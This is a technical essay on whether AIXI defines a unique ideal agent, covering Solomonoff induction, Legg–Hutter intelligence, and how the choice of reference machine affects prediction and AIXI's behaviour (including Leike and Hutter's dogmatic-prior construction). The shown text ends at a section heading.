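# Is there a single ideal agent? Prior dependence, uncomputability and embeddedness of AIXI

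## Ideal agents, AIXI and what uniqueness would mean

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that starts out ignorant of its world, learns about it, and acts to maximize its expected reward. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000, at first under the name AIξ. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) combined two older theories. AIXI makes predictions using Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, a 1960s account of how to forecast data from an unknown source. It chooses its actions using sequential decision theory, which describes how an agent should act once it knows how its world behaves.

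No computer can run AIXI, so it serves as an ideal to compare real systems with. Some researchers also see it as the endpoint that machine intelligence would reach if it kept growing. They assume that there is a single endpoint, and AIXI is defined precisely enough to check that assumption.

### Agents, environments and value

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning by trial, error and reward. In each cycle, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action.

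Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate this with a coin game. A player tosses two 50-cent coins and, before they settle, guesses whether none, one or two will show heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is both coins, worth one dollar, for a correct guess and nothing otherwise. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and the other two outcomes a quarter each, so the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are strongly biased, another guess may be better, and a good agent has to learn that from the history.

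The value of a policy in an environment is the reward it can expect to collect there, but the idea of reward doesn't determine how much later rewards should count relative to earlier ones. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2 per cycle, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the quick agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36, but after cycle 640 the explorer is ahead for good. Which agent did better depends on how much the distant future counts.

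The usual device is a discount: a weight $\gamma_k$ that multiplies the reward $r_k$ of cycle $k$ and shrinks fast enough to keep the infinite sum finite. At the start of the agent's life, the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ is then

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu} = \frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k\right], \qquad \Gamma = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma_k .$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all histories the policy and the environment can produce together. Dividing by $\Gamma$ keeps the value between 0 and 1 when the rewards are in that range. With $\gamma_k = 0.95^k$, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and just over 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away.

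An agent that knows its environment only has to find the policy with the highest value. If it does not know the environment, it can use Bayesian inference, starting with a class of hypotheses, each a candidate environment with a prior weight. After every percept, it multiplies each weight by the probability of that percept under the hypothesis, then rescales the weights to sum to one. A hypothesis with zero prior weight stays at zero whatever the agent observes, so an agent with no idea where it is should give some weight to every possible environment. A universal prior gives positive weight to every hypothesis in the computable class. The weighted average of these hypotheses is the universal mixture, written $\xi$.

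### Weights from program length

There are infinitely many computable hypotheses, so they cannot all get the same weight. Solomonoff gave more weight to simpler hypotheses and measured simplicity by the length of computer programs.

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and a universal Turing machine can imitate every other Turing machine when given the right program. We choose one universal machine as the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine print $x$ and stop. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A long irregular string usually has no program much shorter than itself.

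Solomonoff's prior gives a program $p$ of length $|p|$ the weight $2^{-|p|}$. The probability of seeing data that begin with $x$ is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|} .$$

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, interprets this sum as the probability that the reference machine $U$ prints $x$ when its input comes from fair coin flips. For example, three flips produce a particular three-bit program with probability 1/8.

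Suppose that only two programs fit the data, one of 3 bits and one of 5 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 4/5 and 1/5 after rescaling. If they predict different next symbols, the forecast is 80 percent for the short program's symbol and 20 percent for the long one's. If the long program turns out to be right, the short one is ruled out and the long one gets all the weight. The full theory does this with infinitely many programs. Legg and Hutter's example is the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which most people continue with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers but continues with 58. Solomonoff's prior still gives that polynomial some weight, but much less than the simpler rule, because the polynomial takes more bits to write down.

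### AIXI's formula

AIXI applies the same weighting to programs that respond to actions. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version in one line. For an agent with a lifetime of $m$ cycles, the action in cycle $k$ is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)} .$$

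It is easiest to read from the right.

- $q$ is a program that plays the part of the environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length. $U(q, a_1..a_m)$ is the series of observations $o$ and rewards $r$ that the reference machine prints when it runs $q$ on the agent's actions.
- The last sum takes the programs that reproduce everything the agent has perceived so far and then go on to produce one particular future, and adds up their weights. Learning happens here. A program that fails to match the history leaves the sum and never comes back.
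- $r_k + \cdots + r_m$ is the reward that this particular future holds for the agent.
- The alternating sums and maxima run through the remaining cycles. Each sum averages over what the agent might perceive, and each maximum picks the best action in response, much as a chess program alternates between its own moves and its opponent's.

The two programs from before illustrate the averaging. Suppose the agent has one cycle left and must choose between two levers. Under the short program, the left lever gives a reward of 0.2 and the right lever gives nothing; under the long program, the left lever gives nothing and the right lever gives 1. The left lever's expected reward is then 4/5 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the right lever's is 1/5 × 1 = 0.2. AIXI pulls the right lever, even though the program under which it gives a reward is less probable. With more cycles left, the reward would also reveal which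 program is true, and the nested maxima include the value of acting on that knowledge. AIXI therefore explores without a separate instruction to do so, but only as far as it expects exploration to increase its total reward.

The definition needs no additions to handle stochastic environments, since a stochastic environment is a mixture of deterministic ones. AIXI can be defined more briefly with a discount instead of a fixed lifetime, as a policy that maximizes expected discounted reward under a universal mixture of environments.

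### Legg–Hutter intelligence

Legg and Hutter turned the same ingredients into a scale on which any agent has a place. They began with an informal definition, distilled from many that psychologists and AI researchers had offered: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu\in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu} .$$

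Here $E$ is the set of computable environments $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. The score is the sum of the policy's values in these environments, with simpler environments given more weight. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a discount by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1.

The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it excels in one fairly complex environment and is useless in nearly all others. An agent that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations scores higher, and AIXI gets the highest possible score.

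AIXI ranks highest by construction, because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to mirror AIXI's equations. Rathmanner and Hutter call AIXI "the most intelligent agent possible" in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), but they add that this holds under Legg and Hutter's definition. How much the claim matters depends on whether that definition captures what people mean by intelligence.

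A top score is also an average, so an agent can earn it and still do badly in a particular environment. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" for each one. The player wins the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player has learned to say yes, but this time the stranger responds by shooting the player. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said no and survived.

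### The endpoint claim

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose fourteen authors include Hutter and Legg, places machine intelligence on a continuum. The report uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system that performs at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of experts on virtually everything; the report's illustration is tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists working on one problem for ten years. Beyond ASI is "Universal AI", which the report defines through AIXI and calls "the endpoint on the continuum of (Legg-Hutter) intelligence".

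Their main reason is generality. No agent can expect more reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments with the universal prior's weights. If a Turing machine can simulate every physical process, a widely accepted but disputed conjecture, those environments include every world a machine could be in. Solomonoff's theory also guarantees that no predictor makes fewer mistakes than AIXI's when averaged in the same way. Genewein and colleagues grant that a specialized system, such as a large neural network, may beat AIXI on a given set of benchmarks. But they argue that AIXI must eventually win as the set of tasks widens, provided it has seen the same training data.

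A maximum is an endpoint only if something can move toward it. The report describes algorithms that approximate AIXI from below and improve with more computing time, although the time that brute-force versions need grows explosively for steady gains. In the view of Genewein and colleagues, training a large model to predict internet text amounts to a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression, and adding search and planning follows AIXI's recipe. They judge the arguments that today's methods could reach superintelligence this way "neither complete nor conclusive".

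They concede that AIXI is uncomputable and that modern AI owes little of its progress to the theory. AIXI is also outside the class of environments it considers, so it cannot treat itself as part of the world or reason about another AIXI, though they cite a 2025 extension meant to fix this. They accept that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that must be useful in one particular world, and that no discount is uniquely correct. They note that theorists often regard the choice of reference machine as irrelevant in the limit, but allow that it may matter in practice.

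This last concession is in some tension with their remark that the universal prior is "not an arbitrary choice". First principles may well fix the form of the weights, which halve with every extra bit, but not the machine on which to count the bits.

If improvement has a single endpoint, anyone who understands AIXI knows something about where every sufficiently improved system is heading, regardless of who built it or what they started from. Otherwise, two systems could each keep improving by their own standard and never come to resemble each other.

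### Four meanings of "one limit"

The most demanding meaning of uniqueness is that all ideal agents take the same action after any given history.

In a weaker sense, uniqueness means that all ideal agents attain the same value. Agents that act identically collect the same reward in every environment, but agents that collect the same reward may act differently. Legg and Hutter describe an intricate environment that gives the maximum reward no matter what the agent does, so every policy is optimal there, including doing nothing. Comparing values also presupposes a single reward signal, so agents that want different things have no common quantity on which to agree.

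Ideal agents might instead make the same predictions, but agents that predict equally well can still earn different rewards. Leike proves that if the true environment belongs to the class a Bayesian agent considers, then for any policy the agent follows, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value with probability one. The theorem does not cover actions the agent never tries. If a left lever always pays 0.5 and a right lever always pays 1, an agent whose prior makes the right lever look bad enough will pull the left one forever and forecast its payouts perfectly. An agent with a luckier prior will pull the right lever, forecast just as well and earn twice as much.

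In the weakest sense, uniqueness means that ideal agents belong to one family, such as the policies that maximize expected reward under some universal prior. If we knew only that a system belonged to this family, we would know that it weighs computable hypotheses, updates them by Bayes' rule and plans ahead, but we couldn't predict its next action without also knowing its prior and its goal.

*From AGI to ASI* describes a continuum of scores with AIXI at the maximum, so its claim about the endpoint is about value. A maximum score can limit what machines achieve without determining how they behave, and different agents may share it.

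### What AIXI's definition leaves open

Hutter has long presented AIXI as free of arbitrary choices. The abstract of *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes the theory as "parameter-free", and in 2012 Hutter called AIXI "essentially uniquely defined", just after listing things that one has to fix beforehand. The definition still leaves four choices open, and Leike states flatly that it "is not unique".

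- How to break ties. When two actions have the same expected value, the formula allows either. Leike calls the choice irrelevant, which is right for value and wrong for anyone asking whether two agents act alike.
- What the agent can do and perceive, and where its reward comes from. Leike's example is a robot whose reward might come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a preset goal. The mathematics treats the two alike, although they give the robot different things to pursue.
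- The lifetime or the discount. With geometric weights such as $0.95^k$ the agent looks about 20 cycles ahead at every age. With weights such as $1/k^2$ it looks further ahead as it gets older, in proportion to its age. Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward removes the parameter from their measure by moving the preference about time into the environments.
- The reference machine. Hutter's 2012 recipe allows any "reasonable" one.

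No agreed definition of "reasonable" exists. Legg and Hutter observed that changing the machine changes the weights of environments by at most a constant factor, but that this can be enough to change which of two agents counts as more intelligent. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines are simple. Hutter's *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011) still listed formally identifying "natural" Turing machines as an open problem. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) then showed that a bad choice of machine can make AIXI misbehave drastically. The paper also notes that prediction, by contrast, works with any universal machine.

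## The choice of reference machine in prediction

A string with a short program on one reference machine may need a long program on another, so two people who apply Solomonoff's theory with different machines start with different forecasts. As defenders of the theory usually point out, the program lengths differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be larger than the amount of data anyone has.

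### The invariance theorem

Let $U$ and $V$ be universal machines. Since $U$ can imitate every other machine, some string turns it into $V$: once $U$ has read that string, it treats the rest of its input exactly as $V$ would. The length $c$ of the shortest such string is the compiler constant for running $V$'s programs on $U$. If $p$ is the shortest program that prints $x$ on $V$, then the compiler followed by $p$ prints $x$ on $U$. The shortest program for $x$ on $U$ can't be longer than that, so

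$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c \quad\text{for every string } x .$$

This is the invariance theorem. Running $U$'s programs on $V$ gives a second inequality with its own constant, and the two constants can be very different. Müller gives a simple example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. Let $s$ be the result of a million coin tosses, and let $U_{\text{nice}}$ be an ordinary machine. A second machine, $U_{\text{bad}}$, prints $s$ when its input is 0 and runs $U_{\text{nice}}$ on the rest of the input when it starts with 1. $U_{\text{bad}}$ is universal and needs one extra bit to run any program of $U_{\text{nice}}$. But a compiler that runs $U_{\text{bad}}$'s programs on $U_{\text{nice}}$ has to contain $s$, which takes about a million bits. Given fresh coin flips as input, $U_{\text{nice}}$ prints $s$ with a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, while $U_{\text{bad}}$ prints it more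 than half the time.

The theorem carries over to Solomonoff's prior. Every program on $V$ becomes a program on $U$ that is $c$ bits longer and so has $2^{-c}$ times the weight. Adding up the weights of the programs for $x$ gives $M_U(x) \ge 2^{-c} M_V(x)$.

### What a different machine costs

Log loss is a standard way to score forecasts. The loss on each symbol is $-\log_2$ of the probability the forecaster gave it before it occurred, so a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, 1/2 gives one bit, and 1/8 gives three bits. Because the probabilities of successive symbols multiply, the losses add, and the total loss for a sequence $x$ is $-\log_2$ of the probability the forecaster gave in advance to the whole of $x$.

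Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, derives a limit on this charge in one line. Suppose a mixture $\xi$ gives hypothesis $\mu_i$ the weight $w(i)$. The mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_j w(j)\,\mu_j(x) \;\ge\; w(i)\,\mu_i(x) .$$

Taking negative logarithms turns this into

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) - \bigl(-\log_2 \mu_i(x)\bigr) \;\le\; -\log_2 w(i) .$$

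The left side is the mixture's regret, its extra loss compared with using hypothesis $i$ from the start. The bound holds for every sequence of every length, whether or not hypothesis $i$ is true. In the previous section's example, the short program has weight 4/5 and the long program has weight 1/5. If the long program is right, the mixture's extra loss is $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits on the next symbol and zero after that.

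The same relation holds between two universal predictors. Since $M_U(x) \ge 2^{-c}M_V(x)$, the predictor based on $U$ loses at most $c$ bits more than the predictor based on $V$. With a compiler constant of 1,000 bits, the extra loss over a million observations is at most 0.001 bit per observation. This is why Leike can say that Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run even with a terrible machine. The bound also removes most of the worry about $U_{\text{bad}}$. A predictor that uses $U_{\text{bad}}$ loses at most one bit more than one that uses $U_{\text{nice}}$, because it drops $s$ as soon as the data depart from it. A machine is bad for prediction when it needs a long string to imitate the machine we would rather have used.

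Such machines are easy to design. For example, a machine could run ordinary programs only after a particular 1,000-bit password and print endless 1s on any other input. Its predictor is almost certain that the first symbol will be a 1. If the symbol is a 0, the predictor incurs the full 1,000 bits of loss at once and then forecasts like an ordinary predictor.

A designer can also spread the extra loss over many predictions. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, asks what should follow a run of ten zeros. On a "natural" machine, the program for endless zeros is shorter than the program for ten zeros followed by ones, which needs a counter. On a "gruesome" machine the reverse holds, since program length depends on which operations the machine has built in. A forecaster who gives the true symbol a probability of 1 percent loses about 6.6 bits, so a compiler constant of 1,000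 bits allows about 150 such mistakes. A gruesome machine with that constant can therefore make its predictor 99 percent sure of a one after each of the first 150 zeros. A forecaster who always says 50 percent loses exactly one bit per binary symbol, so for the first thousand symbols the limit on the predictor's extra loss doesn't even guarantee that it will do better than this forecaster.

Neth takes the word "gruesome" from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is grue if it is green and somebody has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every emerald seen so far supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, so the ratio between their weights stays at the initial value set by the reference machine until there is an observation on which they differ.

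Some of this remains even on a machine that nobody would call gruesome. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives the probability of a zero after $n$ ones as roughly $2^{-K(n)}$. Round numbers have short descriptions, so the predictor gives a zero a slightly higher probability after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this by arguing that simple numbers matter more often in a structured world, and they point out that the probabilities have a finite sum. But which numbers count as simple still depends on the machine.

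### Agreement in the long run

With enough data, two universal predictors almost always come to agree. Neth derives this from a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. If two priors give zero probability to exactly the same events, then the largest gap between their probabilities for any event shrinks to zero as we update both on the same data, except on a set of sequences with probability zero. By the invariance theorem, any two universal priors give zero probability to the same events, at least once we rescale them to be proper probabilities.

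Hutter and Muchnik (2007) show in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* that if a computable source with prior weight $w$ produces the data, the expected number of forecasts that differ from the true probabilities by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $\ln(1/w)/\varepsilon$. They measure the difference by Hellinger distance, which gives a 90 percent forecast of a certain event an error of about 0.1. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a reference machine that gives the source 1,000 bits less weight raises the bound by about 6,900 forecasts. This increase is negligible for a system that reads a trillion symbols but large for a doctor with forty patients.

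Hutter and Muchnik show that the exceptional sequences exist by constructing one. It passes every computable test of randomness for a fair coin, so the right forecast is 50 percent at every step. They average a universal predictor with another predictor built for the purpose, and the result is also universal. They prove that at least one of the two universal predictors keeps missing 50 percent by more than a fixed margin, on a share of the steps that does not tend to zero.

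Sterkenburg used this construction in a 2018 doctoral thesis to show that for every universal machine there is another universal machine and an infinite sequence on which the difference between their forecasts does not converge to zero. The 2026 chapter states that this holds for every pair of universal machines, but the thesis proves only that each machine has at least one such counterpart.

For comparison, the thesis looks at a family of prediction rules from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, which estimate how often a symbol occurs. After $k$ ones in $n$ symbols, the symmetric version forecasts a one with probability $(k+\lambda/2)/(n+\lambda)$, where a larger $\lambda$ means slower learning. After a thousand ones in a row, $\lambda = 2$ gives 99.9 percent and $\lambda = 200$ gives 91.7 percent. The gap between the two forecasts shrinks to zero on every sequence. But Carnap's rules learn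 only frequencies, so on the sequence 010101… they would forecast about 50 percent forever. Solomonoff's predictors can learn any computable pattern, but on some sequences the forecasts of some of these predictors never converge to each other.

The exceptional sequences refute strict uniqueness, but I don't think they matter much to a practical forecaster, because a computable source produces one with probability zero. The order in which we choose the machines and the sequence matters more. Sterkenburg notes that if we fix two machines and then let the sequence grow, the difference in complexity per symbol goes to zero, but if we fix the sequence first, we can choose machines that make the difference as large as we like. Real forecasters are in the second position, because their data are finite and the theory gives no rule for picking a machine. They also have to use computable approximations,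 and Neth uses a diagonal argument from Hilary Putnam to show that these can disagree forever.

### The search for a natural machine

Rathmanner and Hutter hope to exclude the troublesome machines as unnatural. A programmer could define a language in which a single letter stands for a long random string, but the program would contain the full string once translated into a processor's assembly language. They therefore regard assembly language as a fairly unbiased standard. More formally, they suggest calling a machine natural if it has a short compiler on some machine that everybody has agreed on. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed on such a machine, and that we would already need to know what "natural" means to choose the most natural one.

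It doesn't help much to drop the agreed machine and require only that natural machines have short compilers for one another. All the machines with Müller's string $s$ built in also have short compilers for one another, since each can print $s$ from a short program. The requirement sorts machines into clusters but doesn't determine which cluster is the natural one.

A second problem is that a machine can imitate an ordinary one with a very short compiler and still yield very different predictions. Suppose a machine runs ordinary programs correctly for a trillion symbols and then inverts their output, unless the input began with twenty ones. It is easy to describe on an ordinary machine, and its compiler for ordinary programs is only twenty bits long. Yet the prior based on it gives odds of about a million to one in favor of the inversion.

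Müller tried to avoid choosing a machine by deriving a weight for each one from how the machines simulate one another. The idea was that unnatural machines should be hard to simulate, as $U_{\text{bad}}$ is for $U_{\text{nice}}$. The weights would come from a random walk through all universal machines. After reading one random bit, a universal machine behaves like some machine, perhaps a different one. The walk moves to that machine, which reads the next bit. If only one of the two possible bits leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that bit. If the walk had a stationary distribution, a set of probabilities that another step leaves unchanged, these could serve as the machines' weights. Averaging over machines with those weights would then give every string a probability that depends on no particular machine.

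Müller proved that no such distribution exists, by constructing an endless chain of machines $M_1, M_2, M_3, \dots$ from which the walk may never return. Machine $M_i$ reads $i$ bits. If they are all zeros, it turns into a fixed universal machine, and this exit is what makes $M_i$ universal. If they are anything else, it turns into $M_{i+1}$. The exit gets harder to hit at each stage, and the chance of missing it every time is

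$$\left(1-\tfrac12\right)\left(1-\tfrac14\right)\left(1-\tfrac18\right)\cdots \approx 0.289 .$$

So a walk that starts at $M_1$ has at least a 28.8 percent chance of never returning. By a standard theorem on random walks, the long-run probability of being at any given machine is then zero, so the walk does not provide any weights.

A second proof explains why a better-designed walk wouldn't help. Suppose a computable rule replaces each output string with another, one for one, and every machine is replaced by a version that prints the new strings. This doesn't change which machines simulate which, so a stationary distribution would have to give a string and its replacement the same probability. But such rules can map any string to infinitely many others, and infinitely many equal positive probabilities cannot add up to one.

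Smaller families of machines can have a stationary distribution. Müller builds such a family by choosing a universal machine and a "reset" string that sends every machine in the family back to it. But the result depends on both choices, and swapping the outputs throughout the family gives another family that works just as well.

Müller interprets the swaps as a freedom to rename things. To write down the state of a gas as a string, we could list positions before velocities or velocities before positions, and each convention makes different states look simple. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. The theorems cover only this random walk, so the general conclusion depends on the renaming argument. I find that argument convincing as far as pure mathematics goes, though a physicist's knowledge of gases may provide excellent reasons to prefer one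 convention.

Rathmanner and Hutter propose using knowledge of that kind. They argue that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, so we should put everything we already know, in the extreme case all of science, before the data. They also describe a variant that supplies this knowledge as an extra input and measures each hypothesis by the length of its shortest program given that input.

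This removes a lot of arbitrariness. Conditioning a predictor on a physics library eliminates every hypothesis that contradicts the library, including most of the odd ones to which its reference machine gave high weight. It cannot rule out a hypothesis that agrees with the library and departs from it afterwards. The machine that inverts its output after a trillion symbols reproduces any shorter library perfectly, so conditioning on the library leaves the million-to-one odds unchanged. Prior knowledge helps if we already have some reason to think that our machine will not make a similar switch later, which is what we set out to establish.

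Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, calls dependence on a programming language the main limitation of Solomonoff's theory. Musat cites a proposal by Ebtekar and colleagues from the same year to define the prior relative to an "information vantage point", so that it favors programs that are short given all the information that already exists. This resembles Rathmanner and Hutter's second variant. Two observers with the same information would still need a common machine to measure program length.

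### A prior as an assumption

Many Bayesians never expected a unique prior. On the subjectivist view, which goes back to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, rationality requires us to keep our probabilities consistent with each other and to update them properly, but it doesn't determine which prior we start with. A prior is an assumption about the world, and it will suit some worlds better than others.

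Sterkenburg's thesis quotes Solomonoff recalling in 2009 that he had long thought the dependence on the machine "a serious flaw" and had looked for an objective replacement. He eventually accepted the choice of machine as a way to put prior information into the predictor. A theorem of Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Hutter, which Sterkenburg refined, makes this precise by showing that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing a computable set of weights over the hypotheses.

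Rathmanner and Hutter think the universal prior is better justified than a subjective one. Before the first observation, a subjective prior has no experience to express, so we need a principle that anyone could accept. They combine Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the facts with Occam's preference for the simpler theory. They compare the result to the standard axioms of set theory, which mathematicians use as a common foundation even though no one can prove they are the only right ones. The universal predictor also does almost as well as any computable Bayesian mixture, with a shortfall that depends only on the mixture's complexity, whereas a subjective prior that rules out the truth has no such guarantee.

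Sterkenburg replies that the insurance has little to do with simplicity. It comes from giving every hypothesis some weight, as the derivation of the regret limit shows, and every universal prior does that. Suppose we replace the fair coin that feeds the reference machine with a biased one. If ones come up 90 percent of the time, a program of ten ones has a weight of about 0.35 and a program of ten zeros has a weight of one in ten billion, so a program's length alone no longer determines its weight. Yet the suitable universal machines together still give exactly the same family of predictors as they did with the fair coin.

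I think Sterkenburg has the stronger argument. Rathmanner and Hutter give a good reason to use some universal prior, but an argument for a particular machine has to draw on beliefs about which patterns the world contains. A predictor can recover from initially wrong beliefs because it receives the next symbol whatever it forecast, but an agent with a dogmatic prior may never take the action that would correct its beliefs.

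## How the reference machine controls AIXI's behavior and the Legg–Hutter score

An agent's prior can keep the agent from ever collecting the evidence that would correct its prior. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter use this to prove that AIXI has no counterpart to the invariance theorem. Changing the reference machine can make AIXI imitate any computable policy, and can also give that policy a Legg–Hutter score close to the maximum.

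In prediction, changing the reference machine has a bounded effect even when a trained network replaces the ideal predictor. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a network that is trained to match the universal mixture of one machine and is then given sequences from the prior of another. If program lengths on the two machines differ by at most $c$ bits, the switch adds an error of order $c + 4^c\eta$, where $\eta$ measures how far the network was from the mixture in training. With $c = 10$, the factor $4^c$ is about a million, so the network has to be very accurate, but the bound doesn't grow with the number of forecasts.

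Expected reward has a similar bound, but it is nearly useless. If one machine needs $c$ extra bits to run another's programs, a policy's score on the first machine is at least $2^{-c}$ times its score on the second. A predictor can spread log loss over many forecasts, but a score lies between 0 and 1, so with $c = 10$ a score of 0.9 on the second machine guarantees only about 0.0009 on the first.

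### The indifference prior

The first of Leike and Hutter's constructions makes all actions look equally good. Suppose AIXI has a lifetime of $m$ cycles and two possible actions, 0 and 1. Take an ordinary reference machine $U$ and build a new machine $U'$, which reads the first $m$ bits of its input as a mask $s$. It then runs the rest of the input, $p$, as $U$ would, except that it flips the agent's action in every cycle where the mask has a 1. The operation XOR does the flipping, since it returns 0 when two bits are equal and 1 when they differ:

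$$U'(s\,p,\;a_{1:m}) = U(p,\;a_{1:m}\ \mathrm{XOR}\ s) .$$

$U'$ is universal, because a mask of $m$ zeros turns it into $U$. Each mask has $m$ bits and so contributes a factor of $2^{-m}$, which makes all masks equally probable. The new mixture $\xi'$ therefore gives a series of percepts $e$ the probability

$$\xi'(e \mid a) = 2^{-m}\sum_{s} \xi(e \mid a\ \mathrm{XOR}\ s) = 2^{-m}\sum_{b} \xi(e \mid b) .$$

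The second step holds because $a$ XOR $s$ runs through every possible action sequence $b$ exactly once as $s$ runs through all the masks, so the right-hand side does not depend on the agent's actual actions $a$. Whatever the agent does, it expects the same percepts and the same total reward, so every policy is optimal and AIXI's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

With a lifetime of one cycle, this amounts to a pair of levers whose labels are swapped half the time. In a longer lifetime, the labels may swap again in every cycle, independently of what happened before, so the agent learns nothing about the next pull from earlier ones.

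An obvious weakness of this construction is that the mask covers only $m$ cycles, so an agent that lives longer again has a reason to prefer some actions to others. $U'$ also makes prediction worse, because all of its programs are longer than $m$ bits. Solomonoff's predictor makes at most $K(x)$ errors on a deterministic sequence $x$, but this bound guarantees nothing about the first $m$ symbols if the shortest program for $x$ is longer than $m$ bits.

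### The dogmatic prior

The second construction works for an unlimited lifetime. It starts from any computable policy $\pi$, any universal mixture $\xi$ and a small number $\varepsilon$. Leike and Hutter define an environment $\nu$ that produces percepts with the same probabilities as $\xi$ for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent ever takes an action that $\pi$ would not take, $\nu$ gives a reward of zero in that cycle and in every later one. They call this outcome "hell". The environment $\nu$ belongs to AIXI's hypothesis class because $\pi$ is computable and the class includes the mixture $\xi$ itself. The new prior combines the two:

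$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

Every hypothesis keeps at least $\varepsilon/2$ of its old weight, so $\xi'$ is still universal. (The definition allows weights that sum to less than one.)

Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The punishing environment starts with weight 0.5 and the ordinary mixture with weight 0.005. Rescaled to sum to 1, these weights become $1/1.01 \approx 0.9901$ and $0.01/1.01 \approx 0.0099$.

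1. While the agent obeys $\pi$, both components give every percept the same probability. Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same number, so the punishing environment keeps its share of $1/1.01$ after one cycle or after a trillion.
2. If the agent departs from $\pi$, the punishing environment contributes nothing to its expected reward. The ordinary mixture contributes at most 1, with a share of 0.0099. Departing is therefore worth at most about 0.0099.
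3. If the agent goes on obeying, the two components agree about what will happen, so obeying is worth exactly what $\xi$ alone would estimate for $\pi$. As long as that estimate is above 0.01, the action that $\pi$ prescribes is the only optimal one.

The agent disobeys only when it expects almost no reward from obeying, because it then has little to lose. Its belief in the punishing environment lasts through a trillion cycles of obedience. But if it disobeyed and received any reward, that environment's weight would drop to zero at once, because the reward had zero probability there.

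Leike later reworked the proof for hypothesis classes that don't contain their own mixture. Each environment gets a copy that behaves identically while the agent follows $\pi$ but punishes deviations, and the prior moves most of the environment's weight to that copy. Leike and Hutter point out that the problem affects Bayesian reinforcement learners generally, if their hypotheses include such environments and nothing restricts the weights. It therefore has little to do with AIXI's uncomputability.

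In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among levers with unknown payouts. Suppose the left lever always pays 0.02, the right lever always pays 1, and the agent has a dogmatic prior for the policy of always pulling left. Once it has seen enough payouts, it values pulling left at about 0.02 and pulling right at no more than 0.0099, so it keeps pulling left and collects 2 percent of what it could have had. Its estimate for pulling left might fall below 0.01 during the first few pulls, but a small enough $\varepsilon$ prevents it from switching then. Because the payouts are deterministic, the true environment's weight in $\xi$ never falls below its initial value, so the estimate for pulling left never falls below 0.02 times that initial weight.

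Leike and Hutter's other example is a prediction task with a reward of 1 for each correct bit and 0 for each wrong one. A policy that gets only every third bit right averages 1/3, while random guessing averages 1/2. With a dogmatic prior for this policy and a long horizon, AIXI does worse than random guessing. It can do so even while knowing the sequence perfectly, because a reward of 0 for one answer reveals that the other was correct. It still gives the wrong answers because, under its prior, a correct answer at those steps would end all future reward.

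### Any computable policy can be an AIXI

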